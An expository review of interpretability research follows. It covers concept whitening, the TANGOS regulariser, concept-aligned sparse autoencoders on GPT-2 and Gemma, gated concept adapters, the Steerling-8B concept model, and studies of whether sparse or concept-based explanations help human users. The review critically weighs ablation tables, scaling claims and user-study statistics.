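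Concept whitening had almost no effect on accuracy. Chen and colleagues took four trained networks that classify scenes such as bedrooms and airfields, replaced one normalisation layer in each with a concept whitening layer, and trained them for one more pass through the data. The changes in accuracy ranged from −0.6 to +0.2 percentage points. However, each network had to align only three axes with concepts, which left hundreds of others free. The small gains could come from the extra training.

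To measure separation, Chen and colleagues computed the average cosine *d*<sub>ij</sub> between the activations for images of concept *i* and images of concept *j*, and divided it by the similarity within each concept:

$$Q_{ij}=\frac{d_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_{ii}\,d_{jj}}}$$

A value of 1 means that an image of an aeroplane is as similar to an image of a bed as to another image of an aeroplane. The average over seven concepts was 0.94 in a standard network and 0.35 in one with whitening. It was still 0.85 in a network with an added loss for predicting the concepts but no whitening, so concept supervision alone did little to separate the concepts in this layer.

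The improvement probably comes mostly from centring and whitening the activations and has little to do with the concept labels. Aligning the axes with the concepts rotates them all together, which leaves the angle between any two vectors unchanged, so it should hardly affect this score. The score therefore shows that the concepts occupy different directions, but not that the axis named "aeroplane" represents aeroplanes.

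Chen and colleagues also ranked images by their position on each axis and found that the axes generally picked out their concepts better than directions found in an already trained network. In another test, they shuffled the values on one axis among the test images and measured how much the loss increased. Shuffling the "airplane" axis harmed recognition of airfields much more than recognition of bedrooms, so the later layers did use the axis where its concept was relevant.

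The meaning of an axis also depended on the layer. In the 16th layer, the images with the highest values on the "airplane" axis all showed aeroplanes. In the second layer, they mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background, and the "bed" axis picked out warm colours. Such an early layer can't represent a whole aeroplane, so the alignment step found the closest simple property. Chen and colleagues saw this as a way to discover what early layers represent, but a reader who relied on the axis's name would misinterpret a high value for a photograph of a white boat on a blue sea.

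### Removing each half of TANGOS

TANGOS made networks more accurate. Jeffares and colleagues compared it with six other regularizers and with no regularization on 20 tabular data sets, each with at most 1,000 examples. TANGOS had the best result on 10 and the second best on 6. On two larger data sets, it raised the accuracy of a more advanced network by up to 0.7 points, which brought the network level with CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees.

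Jeffares and colleagues also trained networks on six data sets with only one of the penalty's two terms, either the one that encourages each unit to use few inputs or the one that encourages different units to use different inputs. The table gives the error on test data, so lower is better.

| Data set | No penalty | Few inputs only | Different inputs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.070 |
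| Credit approval | 0.463 | 0.447 | 0.370 | 0.363 |
| Hepatitis C | 0.332 | 0.384 | 0.207 | 0.219 |
| Chemical build-up in organisms | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.269 | 0.247 |
| Boston house prices | 0.198 | 0.184 | 0.192 | 0.183 |
| Wine quality | 0.673 | 0.671 | 0.653 | 0.638 |

The term for different inputs produced more than half of the total improvement on four of the six data sets. On the hepatitis data, it worked better alone than with the term for few inputs. The term for few inputs gave worse results than no penalty on two data sets and did better than the other term only on the house price data. The differences on the breast cancer and house price data are smaller than the variation between training runs, so the clearest evidence comes from the credit, hepatitis and chemical data.

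The term that improves accuracy more is not the one that favours readable features. In the example of drawings that vary in size and colour, only the term that encourages each hidden unit to depend on few inputs could distinguish the true factors from their sum and difference. Higher accuracy with TANGOS is therefore no evidence that its hidden units are easier to understand.

Jeffares and colleagues gave one example of a readable unit. They trained a network on handwritten digits with both TANGOS penalty terms and ten units in the last hidden layer. One unit had high positive values for digits with a closed loop at the lower left, such as 6, 8 and 0, and for a 2 written with a loop. It had strongly negative values for 3, 5 and 9, which are open there, and values near zero for digits without such a curve. Its final-layer weights fit this description, since a positive value made 0, 2, 6 and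 8 more likely and 3, 5 and 9 less likely. In the network without TANGOS, the units' attributions overlapped heavily. The researchers chose this unit by inspection, described it themselves, and did not report how many of the other nine units had an equally simple description.

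## Experiments with language models

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands at each position. A bird classifier can work with 112 concepts, but a list that short can't cover everything text is about. Researchers have therefore tried applying penalties when training a second network that only describes the language model, a small module that makes the final prediction, or the whole model.

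### Removing one penalty at a time

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how much each penalty contributes by training the same network without it. They invented 1,000 people with six facts each, such as birth date, university and employer, and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to answer questions about them. They then froze GPT-2 and trained a sparse autoencoder on its layer 6 activations. The autoencoder has 10,000 ordinary features and six slots, one for each kind of fact. A question about someone's university should activate the "university" slot and no other.

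For an activation vector *h*, with slots *z*<sub>c</sub> and ordinary features *z*<sub>r</sub>, training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda_1\lVert z\rVert_1+\lambda_2L_{\text{bind}}+\lambda_3\lVert\mathrm{corr}(z_c,z_r)\rVert_F^2+\lambda_4L_{\text{value}}$$

The first two terms come from a standard sparse autoencoder. The binding term is a concept penalty that encourages the correct slot to be the most active. The correlation term penalizes ordinary features whose activations vary with those of the slots. Yang and colleagues call this orthogonality, although the term measures correlation between activations rather than the angle between directions. The value term rewards a slot when a small extra network can predict the start of the answer from the slot's activation.

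Concept accuracy is the share of questions for which the correct slot is the most active of the six, so chance accuracy is 0.167. In the swap test, the researchers ask about one fact and add another slot's direction to GPT-2's activations. The swap succeeds if GPT-2 then outputs the same person's correct value for the fact that slot represents. For example, adding the "university" direction to a question about a birth date changed the answer from a date to Wesleyan University.

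| Version | Concept accuracy, new question wordings | Swap success | Best swap strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.912 | 0.847 | 2 |
| Without binding | 0.167 | 0.053 | 0.1 |
| Without decorrelation | 0.689 | 0.046 | 10 |
| Without value | 0.172 | 0.720 | 100 |

GPT-2 itself answered 80.9% of the newly worded questions correctly in all four versions, because the penalties changed only the autoencoder and therefore the directions that the researchers could add. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their training produced the match between slots and facts, and that this match need not reflect how GPT-2 organises its own activations.

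Without the binding term, no slot belongs to any particular fact, so the swaps were bound to fail. Without the decorrelation term, the correct slot was still the most active for 69% of the questions, yet almost no swap worked. Yang and colleagues attribute this to concept information leaking into the ordinary features. Leakage could make the swaps fail because a swap adds the slot's direction to the activations. If ordinary features already carry the information that a question is about a university, the autoencoder can reconstruct the activations without using the slot. The slot's direction can then point almost anywhere, and adding it has no useful effect. The decorrelation term leaves the slot as the main carrier of this information, so its direction has to matter to the reconstruction.

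The last row is harder to explain. The binding term directly trains the correct slot to be the most active, so removing a different term should not reduce concept accuracy to chance. Yang and colleagues give one figure for each version, without the spread over repeated runs, so a failed training run could explain the result. Their figures also conflict in places. Swap success for the full model is 94.8% in the abstract but 84.7% in the tables.

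The value term also encourages leakage, because it rewards the "university" slot for using the exact size of its activation to encode which university is the answer. In practice, the slots encoded little of this information. The value loss ended at about 3.4, which corresponds to a typical probability of 3% for the correct first token.

Even with every term included, swaps worked only within a narrow range of strengths. At layer 6, 54% of swaps succeeded at strength 1, 85% at strength 2 and 23% at strength 10. Most failed swaps at strength 2 still produced the right kind of answer, such as the wrong university rather than a birth date.

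In a harder test, the autoencoder's slots showed which relations a question involved but could rarely be used to change the answer. Each question combined two relations, as in "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", and the autoencoder had 20 slots. The correct slot was the most active at both steps in every case, but swaps succeeded only 7.9% of the time, compared with at most 2.7% for a standard sparse autoencoder. Yang and colleagues explain that the intervention changes one position in one layer, while GPT-2 computes the second answer from information at many earlier positions.

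With 91 relations from a real database, the correct slot was the most active in 76% of new cases, compared with about 1% expected by chance. This suggests that binding works for longer lists, although the researchers did not report swaps for that data set.

### Pushing feature directions apart

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, penalised the angles between features and then trained a language model to work with the result. In a sparse autoencoder, each feature has a direction, which is a column of the decoder matrix *D*. Their objective for an activation vector *x* is

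$$\frac{\lVert\hat x-x\rVert_2}{\lVert x\rVert_2}+\lambda\sum_{j<k}\langle f_j,f_k\rangle^2$$

where *f*<sub>j</sub> is the direction of feature *j*. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.3, adding 2 units of one raises the reading along the other by 0.6. The second term discourages this spillover.

After training the autoencoder, the researchers fixed its directions, inserted it after layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems. All information then had to pass through the autoencoder, with only 20 features active at each token. The penalty therefore changed how the language model computed its answers, unlike in the GPT-2 experiment.

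The directions cannot all be perpendicular, since there are 65,536 of them in a space of 2,304 dimensions. A classical inequality, the Welch bound, gives the smallest possible average squared cosine between different directions of length 1. For *d* directions in *m* dimensions, it is

$$\frac{d/m-1}{d-1}$$

which is about 0.0004 here, equivalent to a typical cosine of 0.02. This sounds negligible, but each feature has 65,535 others to spill into. Summed over all of them, the squared spillover averages at least 27 times the squared size of the original change. Keeping only the 20 strongest features filters out most of these tiny effects. Miller and colleagues proved that less overlap lowers an upper bound on the unintended change in the output, but their proof assumes a simpler model without that filter. Whether a real intervention becomes more isolated is thus a matter for experiment.

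The researchers found 12 features that respond to men's first names and replaced one with another while the model solved word problems. They tested every ordered pair of names on 30 problems, for a total of 3,960 tests. The new name appeared in the solution 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty. The penalty did not significantly change the share of problems solved correctly. In Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model, a stronger penalty also made the new name appear more often.

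This shows that the interventions became more effective, but not necessarily more isolated. Two other measures assess isolation directly: the share of the original solution's tokens that reappear in the same order after the intervention, and how much the mix of active features changes.

| Penalty strength | Original text kept | Change in active features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 0.000001 | 0.746 | 0.254 |
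| 0.00001 | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 0.0001 | 0.773 | 0.214 |

Only the strongest penalty did better than no penalty, and by small margins. The two intermediate settings did worse on both measures. For animal names, the strongest penalty kept more of the text (0.819 compared with 0.761). For locations, it reduced the change in features from 0.236 to 0.182 but kept no more of the text. These results are some evidence that a strong penalty isolates interventions, but they don't show steady improvement as the penalty grows.

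As Miller and colleagues acknowledge, the mathematics scores provide little evidence about isolation, because the name of the person in a word problem has no bearing on the arithmetic. The penalty also reduced the number of features in use, by about a third at the strongest setting. Some of the reduction in overlap may therefore come from having fewer features to separate, and the model may have lost what the missing features represented.

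Separating the directions didn't make the features easier to describe. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a short description of each feature, then had to pick which of five text snippets the description fitted best. It chose correctly between 37% and 47% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, with no significant difference between penalty strengths. A stronger model might find differences that Llama missed.

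One feature had the description "Aquarium capacity or fish population size". When the researchers replaced the feature for "Mike" with this one, the model wrote about Aquaman and still solved the problem. The feature seems to encode the letters "aqua" at least as much as fish tanks, which a reader could not have guessed from the description.

### Sparsity and decorrelation in text classifiers

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, combined several penalties in models that classify text. They attached a small module to every layer of a pretrained model. For each token, the module computes 56 values, which the researchers call concepts, and multiplies each by a gate between 0 and 1. The model takes a weighted average of the results over all tokens and predicts the class from these averages alone. A model with 12 layers has 672 concept values. The concepts have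 no preset labels, and language models propose names for them after training.

An L1 penalty shrinks the concept values, an entropy penalty concentrates each text's total on fewer concepts, and a gate penalty keeps the gates mostly closed. A decorrelation penalty averages the squared correlations between different concept values. Another penalty encourages tokens with the same dominant concept to have similar values.

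The main test used GoEmotions, a set of short online comments labelled with 28 emotion categories. Scores are macro-F1, the average F1 over the 28 labels, so rare emotions count as much as common ones.

| Version | Macro-F1 | Share held by the ten largest concept values | Average correlation between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All selected penalties | 0.453 | 13.0% | 0.208 |
| Without L1 | 0.455 | 7.6% | 0.228 |
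| Without entropy | 0.462 | 12.0% | 0.214 |
| Without decorrelation | 0.455 | 13.0% | 0.220 |
| Without gate sparsity | 0.455 | 12.7% | 0.210 |
| No penalties | 0.450 | 6.8% | 0.250 |

The gate penalty made almost no difference. Removing the L1 penalty undid most of the concentration. It also raised the correlation between concepts more than removing the decorrelation penalty did, even though the decorrelation penalty was designed to separate concepts. This may be because the developers gave the L1 penalty four times the weight of the decorrelation penalty. The two penalties are also on different scales, so the comparison applies only to this model's settings.

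The penalties had no clear effect on accuracy, because the differences in macro-F1 are about as large as the variation between training runs. The bottleneck itself lowered accuracy. In the main comparison, an ordinary fine-tuned model scored 0.523, while the concept model scored 0.459 with penalties and 0.451 without them. The loss was greatest for rare emotions such as grief and relief. Ranjbar and colleagues recovered most of the overall loss, reaching 0.509, by first training an ordinary classifier, freezing it and then training only the concept modules and the final predictor.

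To check that the predictions depend on the concepts, they set to zero the ten concept values that most supported each correct label. The label's probability fell by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.001 when they zeroed ten random values. A large gap is unsurprising because the targeted values were chosen for their contribution, and ten random values are a tiny part of the 672. The model trained without penalties is a better comparison, but the results differ between datasets. On GoEmotions, the gap was slightly larger without penalties, at 0.32. On AG News, which involves sorting news stories into four topics, the gap was 0.05 without penalties and 0.40 with them.

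The sparsity of the concepts depended on the task. For detecting toxic comments, about 22 concept values were noticeably active in a typical comment, and the F1 score for toxicity fell from 0.716 to 0.708. When the researchers used a language model to fill in a missing verb from its whole vocabulary, 546 of 768 concept values were active. The correct verb came first in 50.8% of cases, compared with 52.7% without the concept modules, and was among the top five guesses in 75.7%, compared with 81.0%. General language modelling requires this kind of prediction at every token, so its explanations may not be as short as the toxicity classifier's.

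Some of the concepts are still mixtures, with names such as "Apology And Negative Emotion" and "Desire Vs Hate", a concept whose high and low values mean different things. A developer can still use such features without understanding them. Ranjbar and colleagues learned an adjustment to each concept's influence, which roughly halved the change in toxicity score when they swapped one identity group for another in a comment. They did not have to identify which concepts encoded identity, but the F1 score fell by a further point.

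### Concepts throughout a model's training

In the largest experiment, Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs trained a whole language model, Steerling-8B, with concept penalties from the start. The model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens of text. Its concept module sits between the main network and the last layer, which computes the token scores.

No existing concept list was large enough, so the developers generated one. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model tagged each passage with its subjects, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags. A clustering algorithm sorted them into 80,000 groups, and the developers discarded the incoherent ones. A language model then named the remaining groups and merged near-duplicates. The final list, which includes a few short lists for matters such as tone, has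 33,732 concepts, 38% of them in the sciences.

A smaller network learned to assign these concepts to any passage and labelled the entire training text. Another language model rated samples of its labels for relevance from 1 to 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. The average rating was 2.94. The developers accepted labels rated 2 or higher because they preferred marginal labels to missing ones. As a result, Steerling's "gradient descent" unit, for example, can achieve a low concept penalty by responding to passages that barely touch on the subject.

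Even 33,732 concepts don't cover everything in a text, so the model also has an "unknown" channel for unlabelled information. Training adds several interpretability losses to the usual text-prediction loss. Some match the concept values to the machine-made labels. Others train the model to reconstruct what the known concepts leave unexplained, discourage overlap between the components and penalise any remainder that bypasses the concepts. Without this last penalty, the model could base most of its prediction on the remainder rather than the concepts.

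The score of each token splits exactly into contributions. The last layer computes the score of token *y* as the dot product of a hidden vector *h* and a fixed vector *W*<sub>y</sub>. The concept module makes *h* a sum of parts, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

$$\ell_y=\sum_c\phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

where φ<sub>c</sub>(*y*) is the contribution of concept *c* and ρ(*y*) is the remainder. Suppose the token "goal" has a score of 6, with 3.5 from "football", 1.5 from other concepts and 1 from the remainder. Removing "football" then lowers the score to exactly 2.5. A user can calculate this effect without running the model again, which is impossible for the slots in GPT-2's layer 6, because six more layers process the change.

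This exactness does not show that the concepts are meaningful. Any vector equals any other vector plus a remainder, so a split with meaningless concepts would be exact too. If a concept adds the same amount to every token's score, that amount does not change the probabilities, as with a classifier's logits. The split also starts from the concept values and does not explain how the main network computed them. Madsen and colleagues accept that their guarantee covers particular questions about the model and does not make the whole model understandable. They also note that a unit named "sports" could carry hidden information about gender while its numerical contribution remained exactly right.

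Steerling can also show which input words mattered. The usual method deletes a word or replaces it with a neutral value and measures how the score changes, but an ordinary language model is not trained on such gaps, so its response may be arbitrary. Steerling is a masked diffusion model, which learns by filling in tokens that have been replaced with a special mask. Because its training includes masked words, the change in score when a word is masked is easier to trust as a measure of what that word contributed.

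### Accuracy and scale

Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This shows that a model with a large concept module can be useful, but it doesn't measure how much the penalties lower the score. The other models differ in training data, method and computing power, any of which could account for the gap.

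Madsen and colleagues made a better comparison with a series of smaller runs. They trained diffusion models and ordinary next-token models, each with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They found that the module causes a small, fixed shift in the exponents of the formulas that relate the best model size and amount of data to computing power, and concluded that the disadvantage of interpretability does not grow with scale. However, the effect of a fixed shift in an exponent does grow with scale. A shift of 0.01 changes the best model size or amount of data by about 2% for every tenfold increase in computing power, which would still be a small change over the range they tested.

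More surprisingly, they claim that larger models become easier to interpret. Four measures improved with scale in both kinds of model: how accurately the model predicts its concept labels, how well it separates the known concepts from the unknown channel, how much of the prediction passes through concepts instead of the remainder, and how well the concepts' internal vectors match their names.

The first two measures nearly restate losses in the training objective. Larger models usually reach lower training losses of every kind, so they should do better on both measures even if they became no easier for a person to understand. It is still useful to know that the interpretability losses don't get harder to satisfy as the model grows, since they might have conflicted increasingly with predicting text.

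The share of the prediction that passes through concepts is also partly a trained quantity, because training penalizes the remainder. Another weakness is that this share rises both when concepts explain more of the text and when concept units carry more hidden information. In the example of the two striped birds, leakage allowed a single "stripes" unit to carry the whole prediction, which would be a perfect result by this measure. A larger network may be able to carry more hidden information in this way.

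Of the four measures, the match between concept vectors and names comes closest to testing meaning, but it still doesn't involve a person using the model. A more convincing test would compare how often people correctly predict the effect of changing a concept in small and large versions of Steerling. The developers of a commercial product chose all four measures, which are easier to improve than results on that test. The evidence supports the narrower claim that larger models satisfy these interpretability constraints better, with little loss in how well they predict text.

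### Do people recognise the concepts?

Madsen and colleagues did test the concept list on people. A language model can give a plausible name to a group of tags that have nothing in common, and another language model may then approve the name. The researchers therefore showed people the evidence without the name. For each concept *c*, they listed the words *w* with the highest lift,

$$\mathrm{lift}(w,c)=\frac{P(w\mid c)}{P(w)}$$

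which is how much more common a word is in passages with that concept than in the text as a whole. A word that makes up 1 in 500 words in passages about gardening and 1 in 50,000 elsewhere has a lift of about 100.

Nine people looked at such lists for 100 concepts, named each concept and rated how clearly the words formed a single concept. They judged the concept recognisable in 55% of their 303 responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%. The sample had equal numbers of concepts from ten subject areas, but more than a third of all concepts belong to the sciences, so these percentages may not hold for the full set.

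Eight people then rated how well several names fitted the same words, without knowing where each name came from. The machine-made names scored about as well as names written by other participants, or better. Both scored far above names borrowed from similar concepts, so the raters weren't approving every plausible name. The test covered 34 concepts, about one in a thousand.

The study supports the names as descriptions of the labelled text. But the concept list predates Steerling, and participants saw neither the model's predictions nor its concept values. A name can describe the training passages well while the unit trained on them responds to something else. The "leg colour" unit in the bird models, for example, did not respond to the legs. The study also used word lists instead of passages, so some concepts that people found incoherent may be clearer in context.

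### Sparse weights

Work on sparsity in language models has mostly concerned features or connections, not the input attributions that the L1 and Gini penalties act on. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models in which most weights are exactly zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. They imposed this sparsity as a constraint on training, not as a penalty with a strength λ. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. This often left a small circuit whose units matched recognisable concepts and whose connections a person could follow.

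Sparser weights made the circuits easier to understand but the models less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to exceed tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. Miller and colleagues group this work with *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which applies sparsity to attention, the step where a language model combines information from different tokens. That method starts from an existing model, so developers don't have to train a sparse one from scratch.

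A network with sparse weights can still have dense attributions. Suppose a network adds 1,024 inputs in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on until one number remains. It has 1,023 units, each with two incoming weights of 1, so it has 2,046 weights in total, compared with over half a million in a single fully connected layer from 1,024 inputs to 512 units. The output's gradient with respect to every input is 1, so the output depends equally on all 1,024 inputs and the Gini coefficient of the attributions is 0.

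Conversely, a network can have no zero weights even though each output depends on exactly one input. This happens when one layer rotates two inputs by 45 degrees and the next rotates them back. An attribution penalty would leave this network unchanged, while a limit on the number of nonzero weights would remove both rotations.

Sparse weights make it easier to trace how a language model closes a quotation mark or matches a bracket, because there are fewer connections to check. Finding which words in a long document led to an answer requires few attributions instead, and a model with sparse weights may still attribute the answer to every word.

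## Studies with human readers

An explanation can help people predict what a model will answer, notice when the model is wrong, or make better decisions when using it. It can also make them more confident without helping with any of these. User studies measure one or more of these outcomes, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. Someone who knows that a bird classifier relies on chest stripes may predict its answers well but still accept a wrong one, because the bird does have stripes and the rule sounds sensible.

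### Predicting a model and catching its errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured several of these outcomes in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. All participants saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model varied. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or just its predictions.

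People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But their price estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than the estimates of people who saw the eight-feature model without coefficients. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because it was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments. In the first experiment, people also said they were slightly more confident in the two-feature model with visible coefficients, but the difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to typical US levels.

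Seeing the coefficients made people worse at correcting a large error. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected the price less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. The disadvantage disappeared when the researchers added a message pointing out the layout, and also in an experiment where people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model.

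These models were linear and were trained without a sparsity penalty. In a pilot, people who had seen the model's two coefficients began to make estimates close to its predictions before seeing those predictions, apparently because they had learned the rule. They could learn it because the same two coefficients applied to every apartment. A gradient penalty doesn't ensure that a network has one such rule for all examples.

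### Sparsity in neural networks

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether training a neural network with an L1 or Gini penalty on its attributions helps people understand it. In the closest study, *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained networks in which one part selects words from a film review and another predicts from those words alone whether the review is positive or negative. A penalty holds the selection to a chosen share of the text, from 10% to 50%, and favours unbroken phrases.

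The researchers then showed online workers only the selected words from 100 reviews that the network had classified correctly, and asked them to judge the sentiment of the full review. Other workers saw the same amount of text chosen at random. With 10% of the text, workers were right 61% of the time with the network's selection and 63% with random words. With 40%, the network's selection was better, with an F1 score of about 0.80 compared with about 0.70 for random words. Accuracy levelled off at around this length, whereas most earlier studies of these reviews had selected 10% to 30%.

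*The Explanation Game* (2020), which also tested explanations from sparse text models on people, argues that longer explanations take more mental effort to read. But a very short explanation can omit words that change its meaning, as in Shen and colleagues' example of a selection that includes "life-affirming" but leaves out the "not" before it.

Their experiment measures how well people read fragments more than how well they understand the network. The network was right about every review, so any participant who correctly guessed the sentiment from the fragments matched its answer. Real users would also normally see the whole review with the selected words highlighted. The part of the network that selects the words takes the whole review as input, so its choice can depend on words that the explanation leaves out.

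Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, found a clearer benefit from sparsity, though not in input attributions. They kept the hidden features of a trained image network and refitted its last layer with a sparsity penalty on the weights. Within this layer, the penalty resembles the one in *The Neural LASSO*, except that the inputs are hidden features instead of pixels. On ImageNet, the penalty cut the number of features per class from 2,048 to between 20 and 30, while accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

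In the user study, people saw pictures illustrating five features that the network used for an unnamed class, along with each feature's weight. They then chose which of three photographs the network would give the highest probability of belonging to that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one, compared with 33% for guessing.

Five features probably reveal much more about the sparse layer than about the ordinary one because they make up a larger part of it. When Wong and colleagues restricted each layer to the ten features with the largest weights for each class, accuracy was 69.8% for the sparse layer and 58.5% for the ordinary one. With only the other features, accuracy was 10.8% for the sparse layer and 55.2% for the ordinary one. A short explanation of the ordinary layer therefore omits much of what the network could use to reach the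 same answer.

One study tested a penalty on input gradients meant to make the network smoother, not sparser. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), people looked at images of digits that the researchers had altered to fool the networks. Images that fooled the penalised network were the most likely to look like the wrong digit to people too. Ross reports *p*-values of 0.07 and 0.08 for the comparison with an ordinary network and acknowledges that the study was small. Participants judged images rather than explanations, so the result does not show whether the gradients themselves became easier to use.

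### Penalising inaccurate explanations

Some attribution penalties try to make explanations more accurate instead of shorter. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, introduced a method called ExpO, which trains a network so that a linear model can describe it well near each example. During training, the method samples points *x*′ from a neighbourhood *N*<sub>x</sub> of each example *x*, fits a linear model *g* to the network's outputs there, and penalises the remaining error:

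$$\Omega(x)=\mathbb E_{x'\sim N_x}\big[(g(x')-f(x'))^2\big]$$

This penalty measures fidelity, and lower values are better. If a network's outputs are −1, −1, 1 and 1 when one feature is −2, −1, 1 and 2, the best line has a slope of 0.6 and misses the outputs by 0.2 or 0.4, so the penalty, which is the mean squared error, is 0.1. If the outputs were −10, −5, 5 and 10, a line with a slope of 5 would fit exactly and the penalty would be 0. The penalty discourages bends and jumps but allows strong effects, and it doesn't limit how many features have them.

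A second version penalises instability, which is how much the explanation *e* changes between nearby points:

$$\mathbb E_{x'\sim N_x}\big[\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert_2^2\big]$$

Computing this exactly would require running the explanation method at every training step, so the researchers used an approximation that discourages the network's output from varying too much between nearby inputs. The fidelity penalty also takes a lot of computation when there are many features, because it needs enough sampled points for a linear fit to leave some error to penalise. A version that needs less computation varies one randomly chosen feature at a time.

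On seven regression data sets, the fidelity penalty often reduced the error of explanations by more than half, and predictions stayed about as accurate or improved slightly. Explanations sometimes became sparser as a side effect. In one example from a house-price data set, an ordinary network's explanation had 11 non-zero coefficients after rounding, and the penalised network's had seven.

Plumb and colleagues then asked 60 people to use the explanations to raise a predicted house price into a target range. Participants could change one feature at a time by a fixed amount, and received a new explanation after each change. They worked with an ordinary network and a penalised one side by side, without knowing which was which or what the features stood for. The researchers excluded six people whose extremely long rounds suggested random clicking. The remaining 54 needed an average of 8.00 changes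 with the penalised network and 11.45 with the ordinary one. Of these participants, 28 found the penalised network's explanations more useful, 11 preferred the ordinary network's, and 15 had no preference.

This is good evidence that a penalty on explanation quality can help people change a prediction. It doesn't show that people understood the network, and because the feature names were hidden, they could hardly have found out what it had learned about houses. The task was also easier with the penalised network for a simple program that relied only on the explanations, so the benefit seems to come from more accurate instructions for changing the prediction. Some participants preferred the ordinary network because they reached the goal quickly with it. Plumb and colleagues attributed that speed to unexpected jumps in the network's predictions that happened to land in the target range.

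### Concepts as decision support

Bogani and colleagues tested whether concept bottleneck models help people make decisions. Their 705 participants used a model's output to do a task, unlike the people who rated the names of Steerling's concepts. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people judged whether birds were Savannah sparrows or Le Conte's sparrows. Each model had six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

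The researchers assigned participants to one of four levels of support. Some had no help, some saw the model's predicted label, some also saw which concepts the model had detected, and the rest could edit those concepts and see whether the label changed. Everyone classified ten items. The model was right about eight of them, so a person who always copied its answer would score 80%.

| Support | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, birds |
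|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of support helped significantly, and none was significantly better than another. On birds, both groups with concepts did significantly better than people without help, while the label-only group did not. But neither group with concepts did significantly better than the label-only group when compared directly, so these results don't establish that the concepts made the difference. Even the best groups were only three points more accurate than someone would be by copying the model every time.

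The two studies also found different effects of showing people concepts when the model is wrong. For misclassified emails, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (*p* = 0.047). The overall averages imply that both groups were right about 87% of the time on the remaining emails, so the concepts helped by making people less likely to accept the model's errors.

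The pattern was different on birds. When the model was right, people answered correctly 90% of the time if shown concepts and 85% if shown only the label. Judging from the overall averages, accuracy when the model was wrong was roughly 50% with concepts, 55% with the label alone and 69% with no help. These estimates could be off by about five points because of rounding, and none of the differences was significant. Still, they suggest that on birds the concepts made people more willing to follow the model, whether it was right or wrong.

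Editing concepts seemed to help more, but this evidence has a serious weakness. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the bird study, the editing group's average accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, which was just significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (*p* = 0.049). But people who edit concepts may also look at the photographs more carefully, and the researchers could not exclude less careful people from the label-only group in the same way, because that group had no concepts to edit.

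Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt that it fully explains the result, since the same exclusion did not bring a comparable improvement on emails. It did bring some improvement, raising the editing group's odds of a correct answer from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of people with no help, as one would expect if people who edit are generally more careful. A fair test would compare everyone who could edit with everyone who could not, and in that comparison editing had no significant advantage over the label alone.

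Comparisons between items have a similar problem. Accuracy was 88% on bird photographs for which people edited at least one concept and 79% on the others, but people chose when to edit and may have done so when the features were easiest to see. On emails, the two figures were nearly the same (82% and 83%).

The bird study also lost many participants, most of them for failing attention checks. Of the 196 people who failed at least one check, 130 were in the no-support group and nine were in the group that could edit concepts. Those who remained in the no-support group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the model's help look less valuable than it was.

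Confidence and trust did not always follow accuracy. In the email task, support made people more accurate but no more confident. In the bird task, people who could edit concepts were more confident than people without help, but those who did edit were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice. Their lower trust may be reasonable, since the model is wrong one time in five. In an exploratory analysis, however, people who could see but not edit the concepts seemed more likely to reject a correct label when some concepts were wrong.

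The conditions in the bird study were unusually favourable. It used two species and six concepts, and every concept was visible in every photograph. The researchers also checked the concept labels by hand to avoid the errors caused by giving every photograph of a species the same labels.

### How many concepts people can handle

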